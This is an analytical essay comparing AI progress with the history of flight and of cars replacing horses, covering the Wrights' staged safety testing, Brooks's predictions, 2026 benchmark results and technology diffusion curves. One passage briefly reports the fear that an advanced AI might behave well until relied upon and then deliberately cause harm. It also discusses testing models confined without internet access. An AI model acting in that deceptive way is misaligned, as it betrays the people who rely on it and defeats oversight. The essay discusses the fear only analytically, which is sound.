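In The Roots of Progress' *Developing a technology with safety in mind*, Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, offers the Wrights as a model for anyone developing a dangerous technology. He stresses that they worked on control for years before adding a motor, flew gliders from the ground, stayed low and landed on sand. They were also lucky that everyone could see the danger. The danger of X-rays was less obvious, and early X-ray workers calibrated their machines with bare hands. Many later needed amputations. Even knowing the danger isn't always enough to prevent an accident. Louis Slotin, a physicist at Los Alamos, died after a demonstration in which only a hand-held screwdriver kept a plutonium core from starting a chain reaction.

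Crawford thinks the right amount of caution depends on the field and that its experts should judge it, since safety always takes some time and money. He doesn't claim that the Wrights' exact method would work for AI. His conclusion is modest enough to hold up against most objections, but it leaves open which of the Wrights' precautions an AI company could copy.

Crawford wrote that the Wright brothers couldn't have solved control without building and testing an aeroplane. One reader agreed only in a technical sense, and replied that Crawford had understated how much the brothers learned without flying one. They got most of their information from kites, birds, isolated parts and the wind tunnel. On this view, it would be useful to ask what could serve as a wind tunnel for AI.

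Small models are one candidate for an AI equivalent of the Wright brothers' kite and glider tests. Another is a full-size model run without access to the internet or anything valuable, which is a lot like flying a glider on a rope. Simulating an intelligent program means running it, so one writer, in an exchange about flight and AGI, doubted that AI could have a true wind tunnel. But a program with no access to the outside world can do much less damage, just as testing a kite with nobody aboard doesn't risk a pilot's life. It is harder to know whether the results carry over. The brothers drew the wrong conclusions about turning from their kite tests, and Langley drew the wrong conclusions about strength from his small models. A safety method that works on a small or confined model could likewise fail on a large one with more freedom.

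Other replies pointed out that some people fear an advanced AI might behave well until everybody relies on it and then deliberately cause harm, which an aeroplane can't do. Another reader countered that AI has so far developed like a normal technology, and that the predicted drive for power hasn't appeared. If so, that is some evidence against the fear, though weaker evidence about systems much more capable than any yet built.

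Three features of the Wrights' situation made their method work. These features apply in differing degrees to frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time.

The brothers mainly risked their own lives. There were exceptions even before Selfridge's death. After the last flight of 1903, a gust rolled the machine over with a helper, John Daniels, caught inside, badly bruising him. But a glider on an empty beach endangered few strangers, whereas a company that releases a frontier model exposes millions of people to risk who had no part in the decision. In the exchange about AGI, someone asked why an outsider should have judged the Wrights' project for safety when only the Wrights could die. That's a fair question about 1903, but outsiders have a much better claim to judge an AI project because it puts them at risk too.

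The Wright brothers also knew at once when something had gone wrong, such as when a bad landing broke a wing. Some AI failures are just as obvious, such as a program that won't run, but others, such as a subtle error in a medical summary, may go unnoticed for months. Early X-ray workers are a closer comparison for those failures, because the harm from radiation often appeared long after the exposure.

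Finally, the Wrights could test control without power. Gravity and wind kept a glider moving, so they could practise steering at low speed near the ground before they had an engine. AI developers can't separate control from capability so neatly, because the training that makes a model more capable also shapes how it behaves. They can still increase its abilities and freedom to act in stages, testing at each one. The Wrights' experience supports this approach, but it also suggests that new problems will appear at the higher stages, as the rolling turns did in 1904. The brothers could survive those surprises and try again, but an AI company couldn't try again after a failure too large for anyone to recover or learn from.

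People who favour releasing AI early can also find support in the Wrights' example. In 1901 Wilbur compared learning to fly to learning to ride a difficult horse. He said it was safest to sit on a fence and study the animal, but most good riders learned by getting on. He favoured learning by practice, though he had chosen to fly over soft ground to make falls less dangerous.

### Fast feedback and slow feedback

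In autumn 2026, Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management, used the Wright brothers to argue that intelligence alone has limits. His column in The Korea Times, *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, attributes their success to constant corrections. They knew from bicycles that a rider can keep an unstable machine upright, and they used a wind tunnel to correct their designs. Langley had more money and an engine four times as powerful, but he had drawn wrong conclusions about the full-size machine from his models.

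Mukunda argues that AI has done best where feedback is quick and answers are clearly right or wrong, as in coding, mathematics and weather forecasting. Feedback in cancer research is slow because living bodies take years to respond to an experiment. He adds that thinking is often a small part of a project. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while the plants that made uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. He therefore doubts the prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten.

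The column treats two kinds of correction as one. A pilot who levels the wings is correcting the machine in flight, while an engineer who changes a wing after a test is correcting the design. Only the second resembles research, and the Wrights' design work supports Mukunda's argument less than he suggests. Their feedback was slow at first, coming from a few weeks at Kitty Hawk each year, and they sped it up by building a wind tunnel to test miniature wings. Biologists could do something similar with better laboratory models of disease, which AI might help to build. But a tumour in a dish predicts a patient's response much less reliably than a miniature wing predicts a large one's performance, and measuring five-year survival would still take at least five years.

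Langley is an awkward example for the argument as well. His models gave him quick, clear feedback, and it was about the wrong thing.

Mukunda's reasoning therefore supports a forecast of uneven progress more than one of a general slowdown. AI research consists largely of coding and mathematics, two of his examples of fast feedback. He cites a model by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought. It gives a roughly 60% chance that fully automated AI research would compress three years of progress into one, even assuming that returns fall as software nears its limits. If that happened, AI could improve very quickly while clinical trials still slowed cures for cancer. Safety might also lag, because a developer can check within minutes whether a model's code runs but may need a year to learn whether the model can be left unsupervised for that long.

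### Whether flight succeeded by not copying birds

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether a judge, conversing in writing, could tell a machine from a person. The AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued against this as a goal for their field in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995). They imagined a similar test for flight, which a machine would pass if nobody could tell its flight from a bird's. No aircraft would pass, though some can fly at three times the speed of sound. In their account, people copied beaks, feathers and flapping for centuries, and progress came once engineers gave up imitation and worked separately on lift, power and control. They argue that AI should likewise aim to produce useful thinking, whether or not it resembles a person's.

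The Wrights' own papers complicate this history, because one of the brothers' most important ideas seems to have owed a good deal to birds. In his letter to Chanute, Wilbur said he had watched buzzards level themselves after a gust had partly overturned them. He believed they did this by twisting their wing tips in opposite directions, and told Chanute that his machine would use the same principle. *An Inkling of an Idea* adds that he once watched a pigeon make several manoeuvres that he thought were too quick to come from shifting its weight.

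Wilbur borrowed from birds more selectively than Langley did. Birds also helped him reject the V-shaped wing that Langley had taken from soaring birds. In a notebook from about September 1900, *Observations on Soaring*, Wilbur wrote that buzzards, which hold their wings in a V, had more trouble balancing in strong winds than hawks and eagles, which hold theirs level.

Hayes and Ford could accept most of this. They concede that copying birds made sense while nobody knew how they flew, and that engineers still look to birds for ideas. They object to making imitation the goal, and Wilbur held a similar view. He told Chanute that people had a better chance of matching birds in knowledge than of matching nature's machinery. He took a principle from the buzzard and applied it in a machine made of wood, wire and cloth.

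For AI, the argument works if thinking also follows general principles that both brains and computers can use, just as the same laws of aerodynamics apply to feathered and metal wings. Hayes and Ford assumed that computation provides such principles. Today's AI systems lend that assumption some support, since they solve hard problems without working much like a brain. But language models first learn through a form of imitation, predicting text that people wrote, and they can now converse fluently. In 1995 Hayes and Ford thought that might always be beyond computers. Flight shows that a machine can succeed without copying nature closely, but it gives little reason to think that copying holds AI back.

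If AI does match human results by unfamiliar methods, it may also fail in unfamiliar ways. An airplane's propeller, for example, might cut a rudder wire, a danger nobody could have learned about from watching buzzards.

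## The aeroplanes of 1910 and the Moon: judging how mature AI is

People also use the history of flight to judge how far AI has come. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, compares today's AI to the aeroplanes of 1910 and human-level intelligence to the Moon, which no aeroplane will reach. Other writers call the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 a Wright brothers moment and expect steady improvement from there. They agree with Brooks about nearly all of the history but disagree about whether developers can reach human-level AI by continuing to improve their current methods.

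### Brooks's analogy

Brooks's *An Analogy For The State Of AI* (2020) starts in 1956, when AI research began under that name. He compares the next half-century of work to getting people into the air in balloons, tethered kites and gliders. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, came around 2010, and he likens it to the first engine light and powerful enough for an aeroplane.

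Brooks thought AI would change ordinary life as much as aeroplanes had, in ways just as hard to foresee. Aeroplanes affected warfare within two decades, and they later carried mail and bank documents and took crowds of tourists to Inca ruins. But he also thought the AI of 2020 would look in hindsight like an aeroplane of 1910, which only daredevils flew. No modern aircraft engine works like those of 1903 or 1920, and he expected something else to replace deep learning too.

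Brooks compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. A century of better wings and propellers would not get anyone there, because the trip takes a rocket, which shares some parts with an aeroplane but works on different principles. He adds that nobody knows how hard AI's equivalent of the rocket will be to build. If the Earth were twice as wide and equally dense, its gravity would be twice as strong, and today's chemical rockets probably couldn't put people in orbit. If it were four times as wide, chemical rockets might never be enough.

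The difficulty grows so fast because a rocket has to lift its own fuel. Doubling the planet's width doubles the speed needed for orbit, and doubling the speed squares the ratio of the rocket's weight at launch to the weight that arrives. That ratio is roughly 20 for the real Earth. It would be about 400 for a planet twice as wide and about 160,000 for one four times as wide. Brooks says nobody could have answered this question two hundred years ago, and he thinks AI researchers are equally ignorant today.

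That is a good argument for being unsure, because if nobody knows how strong the gravity is, it might also turn out to be weak. But Brooks isn't unsure. He says that in surveys he usually gives dates ten or twenty times further off than the next most pessimistic person.

Brooks says he held the belief first and found the analogy afterwards. The analogy therefore explains what he thinks, and any evidence for the belief has to come from elsewhere. By Hesse's causal test, he would need to say why the current methods will stop short. Aeroplanes can't reach the Moon because their wings, propellers and ordinary engines all need air. The 2020 essay doesn't name a comparable limit for AI, but Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) offers two candidates: language models have no lasting memory beyond the text they are processing, and companies train robots in ways that ignore the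 weight and forces of a real body.

### ChatGPT as a Wright brothers moment

*ChatGPT is our Wright Brothers moment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, begins by describing the Wrights' machine, which flew a short distance a few feet up, with an uncomfortable pilot and no protection in a crash. Engineers saw what it could become, and within two decades aeroplanes gave armies a decisive advantage. The post argues that ChatGPT likewise combined earlier work in a form that let the public imagine AI in their own lives. It then asks what AI's equivalents of the jet engine and air traffic control will be.

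This is a reasonable account of public attention but an unreliable way to date a technology. In the replies, one reader recalled someone making a similar point about GPT-3, from 2020, and another answered with a post about GPT-2, from 2019. Brooks would choose deep learning, which began winning image-recognition contests in 2012. If 2012 was AI's 1903, then 2026 corresponds to 1917, when thousands of aeroplanes were in combat over France, but if AI's 1903 was the release of ChatGPT, 2026 corresponds to 1907, when the Wrights hadn't yet flown in public. Both comparisons also assume that AI matures at the same pace as aviation, which it may not.

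In a 2023 remark that Willison (2023) quotes, the technology investor Elad Gil complained that business people treat new AI as more of the old kind, as if someone had called the aeroplane a car with wings. Gil and Brooks both believe in a sharp break between one kind of machine and the next, but Gil thinks that AI has already made the jump, while Brooks thinks that the important one is still to come.

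Scott Aaronson's satire *On overexcitable children* mocks people who see nothing new in AI by portraying them as parents who insist that the flying machine in the cornfield is old news. One reader objected that aeroplanes have never matched an eagle diving on a rabbit or a dragonfly zigzagging over a lake. That's true, but aeroplanes have been useful anyway. Flight arrived long ago for anyone who wanted to carry 300 people across an ocean, though someone who wanted an artificial eagle could say it still hasn't.

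### What an observer of 1910 could have measured

The progress of aircraft looks different depending on the column a reader chooses.

| Year | Aircraft | Distance | Speed | People aboard | Engine power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | Wright Flyer | 852 feet | 30 mph | 1 | 12 hp |
| 1909 | Blériot XI, across the English Channel | 23 miles | 40 mph | 1 | 25 hp |
| 1919 | Vickers Vimy, Newfoundland to Ireland | 1,890 miles | 115 mph | 2 | 720 hp |
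| 1927 | Spirit of St. Louis, New York to Paris | 3,610 miles | 108 mph | 1 | 223 hp |
| 1939 | Boeing 314 flying boat | 3,500 miles (range) | 185 mph | Up to 74 passengers, plus crew | 6,000 hp |

Even the speed in the first row can mislead. The San Mateo Daily Journal (2025) gives 6.8 mph for the first flight, which is correct over the ground, but the Wrights were flying into a wind of more than 20 mph, so their speed through the air was about 30 mph.

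Between 1919 and 1927, three of the four measures fell. Charles Lindbergh's Spirit of St. Louis was slower than the Vimy, carried one person fewer and had less than a third of the power, yet it flew nearly twice as far. Designers had learned to build engines that burned less fuel and ran longer without failing. Anyone judging progress by horsepower would have missed this, and in 1903 would have expected Langley to fly before the Wrights. Brooks's account, in which a better engine makes flight possible, also leaves out the problem of control.

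Wilbur Wright picked a better measure, endurance. In March 1909 the Bulletin, a newspaper in Cairo, Illinois, printed his opinion that no airship would ever fly from New York to Paris, because no known motor could run for four days without stopping. He was right that endurance was the limit, but he hadn't allowed for progress on speed. A four-day crossing implies a speed of about 37 mph. Lindbergh flew nearly three times as fast, so his engine had to run for only 33 and a half hours.

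Extrapolating from distance records would have predicted the first Atlantic crossing fairly well. Henri Farman flew about 145 miles in November 1909, and Maurice Tabuteau flew 363 miles in December 1910. At that rate of growth, an aeroplane would have had the range to cross the Atlantic by early 1913. The crossing came in 1919, after a world war. The forecast would have been six years early, but still far more useful than Wilbur's prediction that it would never happen.

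The observer could not have learned anything about the Moon from these records. In March 1926 the American physicist Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket, which rose 41 feet. Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic the next year, so anyone judging by distance would have expected the aeroplane to get to the Moon first. To see that it would be the rocket, the observer needed to know some physics. People had known for centuries that air thins with height, and the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation for rocket flight in 1903, the year the Wrights flew.

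The observer of 1910 could therefore know that wings would never reach the Moon, however good they became. Brooks claims similar knowledge about deep learning, but nobody has found a comparable law for it. His example also makes the need for a new principle seem like a longer delay than it was. People landed on the Moon in 1969, 66 years after the first flight, when many who remembered that flight were still alive.

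### AI at its best in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) describes 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day. An OpenAI model had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in October. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says he had never expected to see even that proved in his lifetime, and he calls the new result several orders of magnitude more shocking.

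Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen almost as abruptly. The exam consists of graduate-level questions across many subjects, and its makers threw out any question that the leading models of the time could answer. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) reports the first results, from early 2025: 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8% for o1. Google's Gemini 3 later reached 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The first scores were low partly because of how the makers chose the questions, so the rise somewhat exaggerates the progress, but it is still very large for a period of under two years.

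The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on it in November 2026, five points above the previous best. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year. Like horsepower, the index makes a clean line on a chart, but it doesn't show what score a model needs to do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

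### AI at its least reliable

An aeroplane that flies safely on only 97 trips out of 100 is too dangerous to use, but a single test flight would probably not reveal the problem. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of weakness in AI. They wrote 544 prompts that most people find easy, in families of four close variants. In one prompt, the AI has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

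The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and could solve every family of prompts when given four tries. But when Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Much of that fall is to be expected, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent questions right only about 89% of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

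The exam makes AI look a little worse than it is at everyday tasks, because every family was built from a prompt that at least one model had already failed. It still supports Brooks's comparison with the aeroplanes of 1910 better than any of the record scores do. A mathematician can throw away nine bad proofs and keep the tenth, but a hospital that uses a model to read medicine labels can't discard the wrong readings in the same way, because staff may not notice which ones are wrong.

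Robots show a similar gap between good demonstrations and dependable work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from its predecessor's 27.6%. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's account of the model controlling real robots to solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap. It also quotes Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, calling the model "jagged AGI", meaning it is superb at some things and poor at others.

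Marc Raibert, who founded the robot maker Boston Dynamics, said in an October 2026 interview, Seoul Shinmun's *로봇은 일자리 위협 대상 아니다… 새로운 노동력의 원천* (2026), that people are too optimistic about how soon humanoid robots will be commercial products. His team has built robots that do acrobatics, but he thinks a robot that can clean a house without hurting anyone or marking the walls is a long way off. He also said that no robot can yet take the underground across a city and find its way into a particular restaurant.

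### Brooks's predictions and his own scoring

Brooks has done something that few sceptics do. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and robotics, and spaceflight, and he promised to score them every year until 2050. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. His latest update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), came out in the middle of 2026. These are the main AI and robotics predictions that still had dates to run:

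| Prediction | Date | Brooks's view in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A robot that can find its way around almost any US home | Expensive product no earlier than 2030, affordable one no earlier than 2035 | Probably later, as no laboratory has shown one |
| A robot that helps old people with several physical tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Already safe to call correct |
| A robot that carries parcels from the van to inside the front door | In use no earlier than 2028 | Already safe to call correct |
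| Dexterous robot hands on general sale | Between 2030 and 2040 | Open |
| An AI with a continuing existence, at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |
| A robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Open |

In 2025 he added forecasts for the decade to 2036. He expects robot hands to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands for the whole decade, and researchers to try many replacements for today's neural networks without finding a clear winner.

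Brooks says his predictions have held up well and that his main fault was optimism. He had hoped, for instance, that a conversational agent with a long memory would be on sale by 2025. He also admits that he did not foresee the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which went from 46 launches to 582 in eight years.

His record is good, but it looks better than it is because a "no earlier than" prediction counts as correct whether the thing arrives a year after the given date or never. He also counts some predictions as correct when a product seems to have arrived but still depends on people behind the scenes. That is fair when a company promised full autonomy, but it means he decides what counts as arrival.

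One prediction he scores as correct bears on the comparison with the Moon. In 2018 he predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he now says it was large language models. Yet he explains in the same scorecard that language models are deep networks with many more layers, so by his own description the breakthrough came from enlarging the existing technology.

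### Which parts of the claim survive

The 2026 results count most heavily against Brooks's statement that no improvement to the current architecture will reach human level, even in a hundred years. Claude, which is still a deep neural network, has helped to do something in mathematics that no person had managed in 167 years. Brooks could reply that language models only produce text that sounds like an answer, as he wrote in January 2026, and that they need other machinery to keep them in check. Lean is such machinery, and without it few people would have trusted 17 million lines of proof. But Lean can only accept or reject a proof, so it doesn't account for how this one was found.

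He could also say, perhaps rightly, that the reasoning methods and tools added since 2020 are the beginnings of a rocket. But if he can call anything that works a rocket after the fact, no result could count against him. Some of his dated predictions avoid this problem. A robot on sale in 2029 that could cope with the stairs and clutter of almost any home would prove him wrong. The mouse prediction is a less useful test, since he has said he would need a whole new post to explain what he meant by it.

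An early commenter on the 2020 essay pointed out another weakness in the comparison. A traveller who gets halfway to the Moon has gained nothing, because there is nothing useful there. But there are many useful abilities between today's AI and a human mind, and each may teach researchers something about the rest. The commenter suggested comparing AI with the chemistry of living things instead. People thought that making organic molecules required a vital force until chemists made them one after another.

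Brooks's view of AI in the physical world has held up much better. Success at proofs is weak evidence that a machine can lift a frail person out of bed, and Understanding AI raises the possibility that skill at the hardest mathematics doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code. The RoboDojo score more than doubled from one model to the next, which is a reason to be less sure that robots will stay clumsy until 2036. But that test uses camera images and a simulated robot, while Brooks's complaint is about real weight and contact.

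Even if Brooks is right that human-level AI needs a new principle, it matters how long people take to find it. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, from August 2026, Brooks writes that new research ideas take ten to twenty years, and often longer, to reach a solid demonstration. Neural networks took about sixty years to get from their basic unit to today's language models. When a reader suggested that such cycles are getting shorter, Brooks answered that people always think their own time is different.

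They are usually wrong, but here there is a specific reason to think they could be right. An aeroplane of 1910 could not help anyone design a rocket, whereas AI already helps design its successors, enough that the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in November 2026. So we can't conclude that something is a long way off just because it needs a different method. The missing method may still be far off, though, and work that depends on hardware and on tests with real people may speed up much less.

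## From horses to cars: how long adoption took

A machine that works well may still take decades to spread. After Carl Benz's patent, it took nearly forty years for half of American households to own a car. Writers on AI draw opposite lessons from such delays. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier machines did, but Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, points out that horses stayed in use through two centuries of better engines and were then replaced quickly. Brianna Rosen, who works on technology policy at Oxford, thinks past revolutions are a poor guide to AI.

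### Cars, horses and airline passengers

The car figures in this table come from the Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997), and the horse figures come from Kilby's *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (2007). The airline figures are approximate and count a person once per trip.

| Year | Cars registered in the US | Horses and mules | Passengers on US airlines |
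|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 8,000 | 21.5 million | None |
| 1910 | 458,000 | 24.0 million | None |
| 1920 | 8.1 million | 25.2 million | Very few |
| 1930 | 23.0 million | 18.9 million | 400,000 |
| 1940 | 27.5 million | 13.9 million | 3 million |
| 1950 | 40.3 million | 7.6 million | 19 million |
| 1960 | 61.7 million | 3.1 million | 60 million |
| 1970 | 89.2 million | No reliable count | 170 million |

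The number of horses kept rising until about 1915, when Americans already had 2.3 million cars. Most of the horses worked on farms, and cars were no use for ploughing. Tractors, which came later, replaced them. Southeast AgNet (2026) reports farm census counts of 246,000 tractors in 1920, about one for every hundred horses and mules, and 4.69 million in 1954, the first of these counts in which tractors outnumbered the animals.

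Railways had created work for horses. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the number of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, at the height of the railway age. Trains took over long journeys, but they also brought far more people and goods to the stations, and horses carried them the rest of the way.

Flying spread more slowly than driving. American airlines carried only about 6,000 passengers in 1926. In 1971, 68 years after the Wrights' first flight, about half of American adults had flown on an airliner, and only about a fifth had done so in the previous year.

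### What buyers were waiting for

The first obstacle was price. In 1908 a Model T cost $850, more than most workers earned in a year. By 1925 Ford sold the touring version for $290, about three months' pay. Credit helped too. General Motors opened a lending arm in 1919, and by the late 1920s most new-car buyers paid in instalments.

Even a cheap car was of limited use without suitable roads. In 1904 only about 7% of America's rural roads had even a gravel surface, and Congress didn't begin regular funding for roads until 1916. Early motorists bought petrol in cans from general stores and took broken-down cars to blacksmiths. Filling stations and garages made cars more useful, which encouraged more people to buy them and made it worthwhile to open more garages. Governments also had to make rules on licences, insurance and, after a bitter fight, who could use the streets.

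Airlines needed airports, radio beacons and weather reports. Government mail contracts kept many of them in business until the Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936, made it possible to profit from passengers alone. Until 1978, a federal board also controlled fares and routes, which often prevented airlines from filling their seats with cheap tickets.

### The S-shaped curve

If you plot the share of people who have adopted a successful technology against time, you often get a stretched letter S. The line is nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again as the technology runs out of new users. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, give the usual formula. For a technology that everybody eventually adopts, it comes to

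share = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where t is the year, m is the year in which the share reaches one half, and k sets the speed. On this curve, the yearly gain is k times the share who have the technology times the share who don't. It's therefore 0.09k when 10% have it and 0.25k when 50% do.

Economists explain the S-shaped curve of adoption in two main ways. One is that people learn about a new product from those who already own it, so adoption spreads like a disease. The other is that buyers have different incomes, so as the price falls, a few rich families can afford the product first, then the many families in the middle, and finally the few who are left.

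Car ownership took about nine years to rise from 10% to 50% of households. In 1915 there were 2.33 million cars and about 22.5 million households, or 10 cars for every 100 households, and by 1923 there were 51 for every 100. These figures overstate household ownership because some cars belonged to businesses and some households had two. In 1930 there were 77 cars for every 100 households, but only about 60% of households owned one. If the ratio of car-owning households to cars was the same in earlier years, ownership passed 10% of households in 1916 and reached 50% in 1925.

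An S-curve describes the spread of cars reasonably well, but in 1925 it would have been a very poor forecast. Going from 10% to 50% on the curve takes 2.2/k years, so k was about 0.24. Because the curve is symmetrical, car ownership should have reached 90% nine years later, in 1934, but it took until about 2000. Registrations fell during the Depression, and by the end of the Second World War they were only 12% above their 1929 level. The early years don't fit well either, since it took thirty years to get from Benz's patent to the first 10%.

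### Whether newer technologies spread faster

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) study 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and find that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. This "adoption lag" covers only the delay before a country takes up the technology, not the time the technology then takes to reach most people. For American steamships, Comin and Hobijn (2008), in an earlier version of the paper, use a model to estimate adoption at 1813, a lag of 25 years from the first US patent in 1788.

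The 2008 version also estimates that the lag shrank by about 4.3 years for each decade later a technology was invented. The trend was nearly the same before and after 1950, so it started long before computers. Comin and Hobijn point out that it can't continue forever, and it may already have reached its limit. The internet's average lag was about six years, and if lags kept shrinking at the same rate, they would reach zero for anything invented after the late 1990s.

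Fink and colleagues extended the data to 31 technologies in 139 countries. These are some of their averages:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 65 |
| Passenger aviation | 1903 | 28 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

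Digital technologies clearly arrived faster, while electric cars took almost as long as petrol ones had. This comparison depends partly on the starting dates. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a General Motors prototype of 1973, when nobody had a battery good enough to make it competitive. The 4G figure needs even more care because it counts everyone who lives within reach of a signal, even those without a phone that can use it.

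AI looks much more like the internet than like the tractor, so the table is a good reason to expect AI to be *available* almost everywhere within a few years. The table is weaker evidence about how soon people will make much use of it.

### AI as a normal technology

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) divide the path from invention to impact into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and then organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go, so faster research does little to speed up the last one. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

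*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, uses the electric factory as a precedent. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners replaced the engine with a big electric motor, kept the shafts, and gained little. The large gains came mostly in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

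This comparison meets Hesse's causal test better than most because it identifies what caused the delay. A firm that uses AI to write its reports faster but still needs three committees to approve them has adopted a new tool without reorganizing the work around it.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have effects as large as those of electricity, but they expect the change to be slow even if AI's abilities keep improving quickly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a slow transformation can still be different in kind from earlier ones. That seems right, but it doesn't affect their forecast about speed.

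They also concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. In September 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to that. METR's later estimate of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic makes the footnote much more important.

### Jones's "Horses"

Jones's short essay *Horses* argues the opposite. Engines improved steadily for about two hundred years, and for most of that time horses were unaffected. Then, he writes, 90% of America's horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Steady progress had made engines good enough to do a horse's work, and the change felt sudden. He thinks the same could happen to people, and says it has already happened to part of his own job. He used to answer thousands of questions a month from new colleagues, but within six months of Claude becoming good enough to answer them, 80% of those questions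 had stopped coming to him.

By Kilby's count, the number of horses and mules fell 60% from 1930 to 1950 and nearly 90% from 1915 to 1960, so the horse figures are wrong. The decline was also fairly steady. The country lost 6.3 million horses and mules in the 1920s, 5.0 million in the 1930s, 6.3 million in the 1940s and 4.5 million in the 1950s. The percentage declines get steeper mainly because fewer animals were left.

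The decline was gradual because engines became the better choice for different farms at different times. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), cites a wartime study in the South which found that using a tractor instead of a mule cut the running costs of some jobs by up to half. But farmers with a few acres of cotton or tobacco usually kept their mules, because they couldn't afford a tractor unless they also did paid work for their neighbours. According to farm census figures in USDA's *Horses and Mules*, 80% of farms kept horses or mules in 1930, and 54% still did in 1950.

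Jones could fairly reply that these counts overstate how much farmers still used the animals by the end. In 1956 about a third of farms still worked a horse or mule, but two-thirds of those farms did so on fewer than ten days that year. A horse can also live for 25 years, so the population kept shrinking long after many farmers had decided to give up horses.

Jones's argument may suit AI better than horses. Farms switched one by one because a tractor was a large purchase that paid off only above a certain acreage. When an AI company releases a better model, millions of customers can use it the same day for a small monthly fee. Once a model is good enough at some task, it is good enough for nearly all of those customers at once. Jones's own six months are an example, though he works for the company that makes the model, and a wrong answer to a new colleague is usually easy to correct.

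Whether people would then end up like horses is a separate question. *What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) addresses a puzzle that economists often hear: if comparative advantage means a weaker worker should always have something useful to do, why didn't horses? The theory implies only that some task will be worth giving them, not that it will earn enough to feed them. Horses also couldn't own shares or vote for a pension, so their fate is weak evidence of how people would fare in the same position.

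### How many people use AI, and how much

People who think AI is spreading at record speed usually cite ChatGPT first. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix, and concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history.

Narayanan and Kapoor think comparing ChatGPT's early user growth with that of social networks and Netflix is close to worthless. Social networks are no fun until your friends join, and Netflix required a subscription, but anyone could try ChatGPT for free. Two months gave curious people time to try it, but was too short for anyone to change how they work. By their account, ChatGPT took about a year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million.

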